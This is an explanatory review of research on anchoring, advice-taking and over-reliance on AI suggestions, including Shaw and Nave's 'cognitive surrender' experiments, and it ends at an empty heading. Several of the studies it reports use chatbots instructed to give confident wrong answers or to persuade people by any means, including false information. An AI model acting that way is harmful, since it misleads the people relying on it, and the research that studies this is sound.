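# Anchoring and over-reliance on AI suggestions in writing and decisions

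## What anchoring, advice-taking and over-reliance mean

When an AI system offers people an answer, a phrase or a finished draft, their own judgement and wording tend to move towards it. Psychologists studied this effect long before AI assistants existed, using arbitrary numbers and human advisers, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. For example, a pathologist looks at an image of stained tissue and estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells. An AI system estimates 70% for the same image, and the pathologist's final report gives 55%.

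Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, they may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) chose this task for an experiment with pathologists partly because experts' estimates of the same tissue vary widely.

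Whether 55% is a good answer depends on the true share. If the truth is 50%, the pathologist started 10 points too low and finished 5 points too high, which is an improvement. If the truth is 40%, the pathologist gave up a correct estimate. The numbers also don't show how the pathologist reached 55%. Having the 70% in mind may simply have pulled the estimate upwards, which psychologists call anchoring. The pathologist may have treated it as a colleague's opinion and given it some weight, which is advice-taking. Or the pathologist may have accepted much of it without going back to the image, which would be automation bias.

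### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for a value seen beforehand to pull a later judgement towards it, even when the value is uninformative. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune being spun to get a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Participants had no good reason to take the number as a hint, since they had seen it come from the wheel, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

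The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the two median answers were 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference between the anchors carried over into the estimates. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes a courtroom study in which the fraction was similar. Trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read the material of a rape case and a sentencing demand from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered one of 12 months. The demands influenced inexperienced law students to a similar degree, so expertise gave no protection here. An anchor also does not have to be believable to have an effect. In another study, people gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age after considering whether it was above or below 140.

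People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result upward, but not nearly far enough. The pathologist therefore has two possible anchors, the initial 40% and the AI's 70%.

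It is much clearer that anchoring happens than why it happens. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment. In their account, a person who starts from 65 decides that it is too high, moves down a little, checks again, and stops at the first number that seems acceptable. Acceptable numbers form a range, so someone who starts above it stops near the top and someone who starts below it stops near the bottom. Mussweiler and colleagues object that this explains only the effect of anchors outside the acceptable range. A person who already finds 65 plausible has no reason to move away from it, yet plausible anchors also influence estimates.

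Their own explanation is selective recall, which they call selective accessibility. To compare the African share with 65%, a person supposes that it is 65% and recalls facts that would fit, such as that Africa is huge and has many countries. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the person makes the estimate. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. Afterwards, people who had seen the high figure were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and people who had seen the low figure were quicker with words such as "VW". On this account, the anchor affects the estimate by changing what a person thinks about. For the pathologist, the 70% would direct attention to whatever in the image looks like tumour.

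Later evidence counts against both accounts. If people adjust step by step and stop too early, hurrying them should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in all and found no effect of time in any of them. The pooled correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. The first study is weaker evidence, because participants with a time limit reported feeling no more hurried than the others. The fourth is more convincing, because time pressure cut the average response time from about 10 seconds to about 4 and anchoring was just as strong. Röseler and colleagues regard the selective-recall account as already falsified, citing repeated failures to reproduce its key results. That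 account also fits the pathologist's task poorly. *Perceptual anchoring effects* found that anchors distort estimates of proportions that people judge by eye, where there are few stored facts to recall selectively.

Anchoring is robust in its usual form, where people see a number and then give an open numerical estimate, though nobody has a satisfactory theory of it. It is less dependable in other forms. It largely disappeared in the two studies where Röseler and colleagues had people answer on a visual scale or choose between two options. Many AI-assisted decisions are also choices between options, which is a reason to be cautious about using the word "anchoring" for every case where a person drifts towards an AI's output.

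### Advice-taking and automation bias

Advice-taking means revising one's own judgement in light of someone else's. It can be reasonable or excessive. Researchers usually study it with the judge-advisor system, in which a participant (the judge) gives a first estimate, sees an estimate from an adviser, and then gives a final one. The adviser may be another person or a piece of software. An anchoring experiment normally has no first estimate, and the number shown to participants is often random. But an adviser's number is supposed to be informative, so a judge who ignored it completely would usually be making a mistake.

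Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. If the true tumour share is 50%, the pathologist's 40% is 10 points too low and the AI's 70% is 20 points too high, but the midpoint is only 5 points too high. If both estimates had been too high, the midpoint would have been worse than the better one. Over many cases, though, averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is more accurate than relying on either alone.

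Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, and they distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. Suppose a pathologist uses software that highlights suspicious areas on a slide. If the software fails to highlight a small tumour and the pathologist therefore overlooks it, that is an omission error. If it highlights harmless inflammation and the pathologist reports a tumour there, that is a commission error. In both cases, the slide contained the information the pathologist needed to catch the mistake.

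Each of the three ideas implies something different about the pathologist. If anchoring explains the move to 55%, a number from a wheel of fortune would also have produced part of the move. Advice-taking implies that the pathologist would have moved less for a source with a poor record. Automation bias implies that the pathologist skipped a check they could have made. Experimenters can partly distinguish the three by telling participants that a number is random, varying the adviser's accuracy, or recording whether participants open the evidence before they accept an answer.

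In practice, these concepts overlap. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on an AI's output as one aspect of automation bias. In their fourth study, Röseler and colleagues presented the anchors as example answers from another participant, and they concede that this made it resemble an advice-taking experiment. Skipping a check can be sensible if the machine is very reliable and the check is slow. An AI's estimate is rarely a random number, so moving towards it is not by itself evidence of bias. Tversky and Kahneman called mental shortcuts of this kind "usually effective" but said they cause systematic errors.

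### Measuring how far a person moves

The usual measure of movement is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that a person covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the pathologist this is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 15/30 = 0.5. The value is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. It is negative if they move away from the advice, as when the pathologist sees 70%, distrusts the software and drops to 35%. It is above 1 if they overshoot the advice, for instance by reporting 80%.

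The best weight can be calculated if the person's errors and the adviser's errors are independent, centred on zero, and have variances P and A. A final estimate that gives weight w to the advice then has the error variance (1 − w)²P + w²A, which is smallest when w = P / (P + A). For two equally good judges, the best weight is 0.5, and the variance is half what either would have alone. If the AI's typical error is half the size of the pathologist's, its variance is a quarter as large and the best weight is 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues likewise give 50% as the generally rational weight for well-meant, independent advice, and they cite research that puts the actual average at about 30%. By that standard, people usually give advice too little weight. The same paper also cites a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help, where the mean weight was about 0.54.

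That 30% and the 36% from the wheel of fortune are weak evidence that people heed a random number as much as a real adviser, because participants in the advice studies had already committed to an answer and Tversky and Kahneman's participants had not. The independence condition is also hard to meet with AI. A pathologist and an AI system look at the same image, and a patch of large, oddly shaped cells may mislead both in the same direction.

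The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, so the weight is undefined and the case drops out of the analysis. When the two are close, the result can be absurd. If the pathologist first says 40%, the AI's figure is 41%, and the pathologist then settles on 45%, the weight of advice is 5.

Researchers often clip such values, counting everything below 0 as 0 and everything above 1 as 1, which distorts the mean. For example, if four pathologists all begin at 40%, see advice of 70%, and finish at 31%, 40%, 49% and 58%, their weights are −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.15. Clipping changes the −0.3 to 0 and raises the mean by half, to 0.225, because it treats the person who moved away from the advice as having ignored it. When many people move past the advice, clipping instead makes its influence look smaller than it was.

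One alternative ignores the direction of the change. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the final estimate and the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, and for the original case it is still 0.5. But a pathologist who lowers an estimate from 40% to 25% after seeing advice of 70% scores 0.25, the same as one who raises it to 47.5%, so the measure doesn't distinguish distrust from mild acceptance. It also gives 0.5 whenever the advice matches the first estimate and the person then changes that estimate by any amount.

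A better option with many cases is to rearrange the formula:

final = (1 − w) × first + w × advice

Researchers can then estimate w by regression over the whole set of judgements, without division or clipping, as Rosbach and colleagues did in their pathology experiment. Regression works less well when first estimates and advice rise and fall together, as they will if both depend on the same image, because their influences are then hard to separate.

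None of these measures accounts for how accurate the AI's advice was, so a weight of 0.5, for example, cannot by itself show over-reliance.

### Measuring whether the person should have moved

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For decisions with a known correct answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way of counting in 2023 that many later studies use, among them von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. Only cases in which the first answer and the AI's answer differ, and one of them is right, enter the count. Each of these can end in one of four ways:

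- The person was wrong and switches to the AI's right answer (a correct switch).
- The person was right and switches to the AI's wrong answer (a mistaken switch, which is over-reliance in the strict sense).
- The person was right and keeps that answer against a wrong AI (a correct stay).
- The person was wrong and keeps that answer against a right AI (a mistaken stay, which is under-reliance).

Cases of agreement are left out because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI. If the pathologist and the AI both initially judge a sample good enough for sequencing, and the report agrees, the report would very likely have been the same without the AI. The AI's agreement may have made the pathologist more confident, or less inclined to look again, but the answers can't show this. What counts as agreement also depends on the question. One common sequencing method needs at least 25% tumour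 cells, so the pathologist's estimate of 40% and the AI's of 70% both mean the sample has enough, despite being 30 points apart.

For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two options, one of them correct. The AI is right on 60 questions and the person on the other 40. After seeing the AI's answer, the person switches to it on 45 of the 60 questions where the AI is right and on 20 of the 40 where it is wrong.

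| | Person switches | Person stays |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first answer wrong (60 cases) | 45 correct switches | 15 mistaken stays |
| AI wrong, first answer right (40 cases) | 20 mistaken switches | 20 correct stays |

The person switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of the 40 cases where they had been right, so the rate of over-reliance is 50%. Even so, the final score is 45 + 20 = 65 correct answers out of 100, compared with 40 for the person alone and 60 for always following the AI. The person does better than either because they switch somewhat selectively, 75% of the time when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong. Someone who switched equally often but at random would average 53.

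A more stubborn person might switch in only 20 of the 60 cases and 4 of the 40. Over-reliance falls to 10%, but the final score also falls, to 20 + 36 = 56, which is worse than following the AI every time. This second person would look far better in a study that reported only over-reliance. Reporting only final scores would hide the 20 correct answers that the first person abandoned, which matter if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. In pathology, for example, overestimating the tumour share is generally more dangerous than underestimating it.

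Cruder measures mislead in other ways. If we add 200 cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start and the person kept the answer, the first person's final answers match the AI's in 265 of 300 cases, or 88%. Someone who never saw the AI's answers would still match them in 200 of 300, or 67%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, found that eight reported this kind of agreement rate and eight reported how often people switched, but neither measure shows whether people should have followed the AI.

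Studies define over-reliance in more than one way. Ten of the 22 use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts any final answer that repeats an AI's mistake, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. Another ten use the strict count set out above. Suppose the person and the AI were both wrong in 30 of those 200 agreements. The first person's over-reliance would then be 50 out of 70, about 71%, on the traditional view, but 50% on the strict count. The behaviour is identical, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if both use the same definition.

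The strict count has limits as well. With three or more options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Von Felten and colleagues had people tell apart a cold, influenza and dengue fever. If the patient has dengue, a participant who switches from "cold" to the AI's "influenza" fits none of the four outcomes. The count also requires an answer given before the AI's suggestion appears, but most everyday software shows its suggestion immediately. Having to answer first may well make people more careful than they would be at work.

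### Why writing needs other measures

Most of these measures don't work when the AI's output is text. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a patient about a test result. The doctor keeps the order of the paragraphs, softens two sentences, deletes a claim about side effects and leaves in a reassuring phrase that the doctor would never have thought of alone. The doctor wrote no earlier letter to compare with, so "switching" has no clear meaning, and we can't measure how far the doctor moved from a first estimate toward the advice. The deleted claim may have been false, but the reassuring phrase is neither true nor false, and two good doctors could disagree about whether it is kind or too hopeful for this patient.

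Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people can rely on such output at several levels at once, accepting a word, a sentence or the choice of topic while rejecting the rest. A chatbot may also persuade someone who still doesn't do what it recommends, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. Reliance is also harder to identify in a conversation, because by the tenth exchange the person's questions already reflect the earlier answers, and there is no single moment when the person receives advice and decides whether to take it.

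They suggest measuring how much of the AI's wording or meaning remains in the final text and, where no standard of correctness exists, checking whether the person achieved what they set out to do. Overlap doesn't necessarily show over-reliance, because a writer may keep a sentence that says exactly what they meant. To tell whether the AI's words displaced the writer's own, researchers need some evidence of what the person would have written without help. Inline suggestions are phrases that appear while someone types and can be accepted with a key press, so the writer may never have finished forming a sentence of their own. Researchers therefore have to compare people who saw suggestions with people who did not.

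## The view that AI suggestions take the place of judgement

A person with a hard question normally tries an idea, notices that something doesn't fit, and tries again. The view examined here is that an AI system's answer ends this search early. The answer takes no effort to get and reads as if someone had already done the work, so the person stops looking and adopts it. Whether they are right then depends on whether the AI is right. Shaw and Nave (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

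### System 3, surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave start from a distinction, made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and effortless, as when someone adds 2 + 2. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone works out 1,347 × 12. People avoid that effort when they can. On the standard account, they turn to System 2 mainly when an intuitive answer conflicts with something they know or leaves them unsure.

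Shaw and Nave add System 3 to these two systems. It is reasoning that a machine does outside the brain, and they define it as external, automated, data-driven and dynamic (it responds to the user). An answer from System 3 takes about as little effort as an intuition but looks like the product of analysis. Their main claim is that a fluent, confident answer removes the doubt that would otherwise have started deliberation, so System 2 stays idle and the person feels surer than before.

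Cognitive offloading, an older and narrower idea, means handing a bounded task to a tool while keeping charge of the problem. Someone comparing two loans is offloading if they ask a chatbot to add up the monthly payments and then decide which loan suits them. A calculator would have done as well. If they ask the chatbot which loan to take and sign for that one, they have surrendered the decision. Nave adds in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that the person does so without recognising that they have handed over the decision.

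In Shaw and Nave's theory, a person who offloads uses the AI's output in their own reasoning before they answer, whereas a person who surrenders has at most a brief intuition, consults the AI and answers without deliberating. In an extreme form of surrender, "autopilot", the person passes the question to the AI without taking it in. Shaw and Nave don't regard surrender as irrational in itself, and accept that it may be the best policy where the AI is more accurate.

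### Three experiments with an unreliable chatbot

The experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question suggests a wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

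Participants with AI access had a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. They could talk to it about anything, but if they asked about the puzzle, instructions they didn't know about made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short and confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 25 points higher when the chatbot was right and 14 points lower (rounded to 15 in the abstract) when it was wrong. Average confidence was 77% with access and 65% without, although about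 half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The third experiment tested whether 450 online participants would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Just over half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot, as a baseline. The accuracy figures below include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, but the last column covers only puzzles on which they did.

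| | Correct without AI | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Followed a wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people overrode the chatbot when it was wrong, from 20% to 42%, and made them slightly more likely to follow it when it was right, as one would hope from people paying attention. But their unaided accuracy also rose, and wrong chatbot answers still lowered their accuracy nearly 19 points below that level, compared with a drop of about 12 points for the group without pay or feedback. Participants' confidence ratings after each puzzle were higher with AI access than without it, and no lower when the AI was wrong.

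The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them a 30-second limit per puzzle. The limit cut accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy by around 8 or 9 points whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice remained large. In the raw figures, people with the limit consulted the AI on 50% of puzzles, against 54% for those without it, and followed wrong answers at about the same rate (72% and 75%). Shaw and Nave had expected hurried people to rely on the AI more. Time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer instead of correcting it only in the pooled analysis of all three experiments, and that result was only just statistically significant.

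That analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, including a small online repeat of the first experiment. The odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more affected, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard were less affected.

The 80% following rate overstates how often the chatbot overturned people's judgement, because its wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make alone, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. A rough estimate of its effect can be made by assuming that it affected only those who opened it. This seems reasonable, since in the later experiments people who rarely or never used it scored about the same as on unaided puzzles. In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on 52.8%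 of the puzzles where it was wrong, and accuracy over all such puzzles fell by 14.3 points. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives a loss of about 27 right answers for every 100 consultations of a wrong chatbot. So in roughly a third of the 80 cases of following, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one, and in most of the others the person would probably have made the same mistake unaided. A loss of 27 in 100 is still large. The same calculation for right advice gives a gain of about 46 in 100.

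### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined the earlier decision of whether to answer at all. If a ready answer stops people from searching for their own, it should also stop them from noticing that they don't know enough to answer.

In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, because a language model is likely to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. In the first experiment people could query it live, and in the later ones they saw answers it had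 given earlier. In Study 4 the answer appeared automatically beside each question. In the "stakes" condition, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

| Share of questions on which people declined to answer | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, no stakes / stakes | 812 | 17% / 21% | 1% / 2% |
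| Study 3, no stakes / stakes | 843 | 32% / 41% | 2% / 8% |
| Study 4, no stakes / stakes | 853 | 35% / 39% | 1% / 7% |

The effect is large and appeared every time. In Study 2, which may have prompted guessing by asking for confidence ratings, people declined less often even without AI. In that study's conditions without stakes, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people working alone and 76 for people with AI. Across all the conditions without stakes, people with AI answered more questions but got only 9% of them right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI must therefore have displaced correct answers that some people would have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

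With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and overrode it more, which slightly improved their accuracy with AI. In Study 3, for example, it rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would blunt the effect of stakes on willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in three attempts. Stakes and AI had roughly independent effects, and the effect of AI was much larger. On the Study 3 averages, someone with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while someone without it lost about 3 cents.

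Marcoccia and colleagues chose a nearly always wrong AI so that nobody could explain the result as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. They concede that this leaves open whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Their design also doesn't rule out sensible delegation as well as they claim, because the participants had no way of knowing that this AI was bad at this task. They knew AI systems from elsewhere, and the better ones are often right about such things. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but were frequently correct on the others. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering has a positive expected return whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so a participant who thought the AI was right 70% of the time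 had good reason to answer, even with money at stake.

### Does following a wrong answer show that no thinking took place?

Nave argued for this view most directly in an April 2026 call, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Nave said the key finding is that people end up "worse off" than they would have been without the AI, and that the second sign of surrender is that they are also more confident.

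Both signs can also appear without surrender. Anyone who gives advice some weight will do worse when it is wrong than they would have done alone, however carefully they weigh it. A pathologist who averages a correct estimate with a colleague's bad one ends up with a worse estimate despite thinking throughout. People also normally feel surer after a second opinion, even a wrong one if nothing marks it as wrong. Pires points out in *Surrendering to AI* that the choice is usually between two fallible systems. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored about 51%, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 46% for people without it. This result helps assess whether following the advice was sensible, but not whether people were thinking.

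A more serious weakness is how Shaw and Nave scored surrender. They took every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, and sorted these cases by the person's final answer. Following the chatbot counted as surrender (73.2% of cases). Rejecting it and answering correctly counted as offloading (19.7%), and the remaining 7.1% rejected it but were still wrong. But their theory separates surrender from offloading by whether the person deliberated, which these categories don't measure. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered, while a person who copied a correct answer without reading the question would not be counted. "Offloading" is also an odd name for rejecting the chatbot's answer, since the person has handed nothing over.

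Inferring deliberation from a right answer is also problematic. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys criticises two-system accounts for assuming that only deliberation can produce certain answers. Experiments by Bago and De Neys, summarised by the British Psychological Society, suggest that people seldom reach a right answer by correcting a wrong intuition, and that many who answer correctly had the right intuition from the start. This finding depends on the researchers having prevented people from deliberating before their first answers, which critics may doubt. If the finding holds, some of the people who overrode the chatbot simply had a good intuition and stuck to it.

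The strongest argument for this view is that people could easily have checked the answers. Adding $1.10 and 10 cents takes a couple of seconds, and most people who consulted a wrong chatbot evidently made no such check. But most people working alone skipped it too, or they would have scored above 46%. The chatbot made an existing habit worse, and its effect on right answers shows by how much.

Shaw and Nave saw trust as a rival explanation, and meant the third experiment partly as a test of it. If people follow an AI because they believe it is accurate, then seeing its errors should make them follow it less. The rate of following fell by 22 percentage points, though Shaw and Nave stress that most people still followed the AI. But each person had only six puzzles with the chatbot, so a few errors had to outweigh whatever they already believed about ChatGPT. Participants were also given pay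 and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the effect of feedback from that of pay. Their participants first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. For the first four conversations the AI was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth question it always argued against the participant's first answer. When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI persuaded them 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Over four experiments, people without such feedback were no better at resisting the bad assistant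 than the good one. The bad assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the good one 38%.

These participants adjusted to the assistant's record, so they had not stopped thinking and were keeping some account of how far to trust it. They were much worse at judging what it told them. In the first experiment, false claims persuaded them slightly more often than true ones (82% against 76%, a difference that could be chance). This suggests that people judge the adviser but leave the answer itself largely unexamined, which is a weaker form of displacement than Shaw and Nave's. The test was hard, though, because participants had felt very unsure about the last question and the AI had instructions to persuade them by any means, including false information.

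### Is "System 3" an explanation or a label?

In a 2026 critique written with the help of an AI model, Shimabukuro argues that System 3 does not explain why people accept an AI's answer. Shaw and Nave say that surrender happens when outputs are "fast, fluent, and seemingly authoritative", but this describes the situation without identifying a mechanism. People might take fluency as a sign of truth or defer to what they see as an authority, and the two would call for different remedies. Shimabukuro also finds that System 3 predicts nothing that the older theory of automation bias does not. The puzzles could not have revealed "autopilot", because they are built to provoke an intuition first.

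This criticism is largely right about the theory, though it does not affect the accuracy figures. The paper responds that the older term, automation bias, covers particular errors of omission or commission, while surrender is a broader dependence in which a person stops deliberating. But the experiments did not measure deliberation, so they do not show that this difference is real. Marcoccia and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. They list three possible mechanisms without choosing among them: trusting the AI, seeing less downside to committing to an answer, and feeling less doubt because the answer is fluent.

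A related objection is that people have always deferred to doctors and lawyers. When the interviewer on the Capitol Forum call suggested asking a human expert, Nave replied that no human is available at all hours and never tires, and Shaw said that an expert knows one field while a chatbot will answer questions on any. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education that human advice also comes with hesitation and admissions of ignorance, which prompt the listener to think. These differences in availability, range and tone are good reasons to expect more deference to AI, but a theory of advice-taking could include all of them without a third system.

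Other researchers have begun to use the distinction between surrender and offloading to explain their findings. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they retained, while calculators and spreadsheets had caused no such loss. The paper attributes this to surrender, arguing that students kept control of the reasoning when they used the older tools. But less practice would by itself reduce learning, whether or not students had surrendered their reasoning, so the finding is consistent with the theory but does not test it.

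### Findings that would count against the view

The simplest test would be to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. If most people who follow a wrong chatbot had already made the same mistake, the chatbot mainly confirms errors, and the term "surrender" exaggerates its effect. The estimate of one in three for the first experiment partly supports this, but it is inferred from averages rather than counted from individual answers.

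Evidence about how people reached their answers would be more damaging to the theory. If people who followed a wrong answer had spent as long on the puzzle as people working alone, reread it as often, and could give reasons beyond the chatbot's explanation, they would have deliberated and been misled, which the theory treats as a different route. Shaw and Nave also suggest that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning was their own. This is the part of the theory that most clearly goes beyond automation bias. Researchers could test it by asking people afterwards where each answer came from, and accurate replies would count against it.

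Researchers could test whether the "I don't know" result depends on what people believe about the AI by telling one group that the system is wrong on nine film questions out of ten. If people in that group went back to declining about a third of the questions, trust would explain most of the effect. If they kept answering, the mere presence of an answer would explain it, as the view requires.

Finally, if System 3 is distinct, people should respond to it differently than to a human adviser with the same record. If they deferred equally to both, there would be no need for a separate theory for machines. The one direct comparison so far supports Shaw and Nave. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. However, the human advisers were other participants,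 and some of them argued badly even for correct answers. A fairer test would give people the same words and vary only whether they believed a person or a machine had written them.

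## The view that following AI suggestions is mostly sensible

An AI system's answer usually carries information about the question, because such systems are right far more often than chance. The number on a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa, so nobody has a reason to move an estimate towards it. On this view, a person who moves towards the AI system's answer is using evidence, which is sometimes wrong and then misleads careful people too. Supporters of this view think people do make mistakes with advice, but more often by taking too little of it than too much.

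### The objection to the word "bias"

*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) points out that an anchor can be a good place to start. Someone bidding for a four-bedroom house can reasonably begin with the price of the three-bedroom house next door and add something for the extra room. Whether this goes wrong depends on the anchor and the size of the adjustment. Collins is arguing against *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which attributes people's agreement with a mistaken AI to anchoring bias.

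In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, people predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students, and after each one they saw the right answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it was. In the test, 47 people judged 36 more students, seeing the AI's prediction for each. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, so it was right in 58% of cases. People rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% of the time when they had 25. The researchers concluded that extra time reduces anchoring.

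Their own definition of anchoring shows what is wrong with this inference. They model a person as combining three things, here with similar exponents on the first two left out:

odds of a pass = prior odds × evidence in the student's record × (evidence in the AI's prediction)^β

β is 1 for a rational person and above 1 for an anchored person, who treats the AI's prediction as stronger evidence than it is. If an AI is right 85% of the time, its prediction of a "pass" favors passing by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Participants who believed the researchers' 85% figure and started with even odds should have overruled the AI only when the student's record pointed the other way more strongly than that. At the AI's real accuracy in the test, its predictions justified odds of only about 1.4 to 1. Because the researchers measured only how often people agreed with the AI, a rational participant would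 have looked heavily anchored. Collins makes the same point without the arithmetic and adds that participants had good reason to believe the 85%, since their practice had confirmed it.

The effect of time is also ambiguous. People with 25 seconds can read more of the student's record, and with more evidence of their own they should overrule the AI more often. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and Röseler and colleagues, in the studies described earlier, found that time pressure made no difference to ordinary anchoring. In defence of the deception, Rastogi and colleagues note that real systems often become less accurate when they meet new kinds of cases, so users' trust is misplaced. This does happen, and it is a reason to give users an up-to-date accuracy figure, but it does not show that their reasoning is biased.

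The second experiment, with 479 people, is harder to dismiss. The researchers trained a new AI without three useful facts that participants could see, including weekly hours of study. The AI was right 60% of the time and people working alone 61.9% of the time. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time. A group who saw its predictions and had the same 25 seconds for these cases were right only 37.5% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues count this as harm from anchoring. Collins replies that the AI also helped people whenever it was right, and that they could have avoided the harm only by ignoring it altogether.

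As a rough check, the published averages imply that in this group the AI raised accuracy from about 70% to 81% on the cases it got right, and lowered it from about 50% to 31% on the cases it got wrong. In both situations, people deferred to the AI in slightly more than a third of the cases where doing so would change whether they were right. This moderate influence was reasonable given what they had been led to believe. But they showed no ability to tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones, even though they had information that it lacked. Collins's argument explains how much they followed the AI, but not why they did so this indiscriminately.

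### How much weight advice deserves

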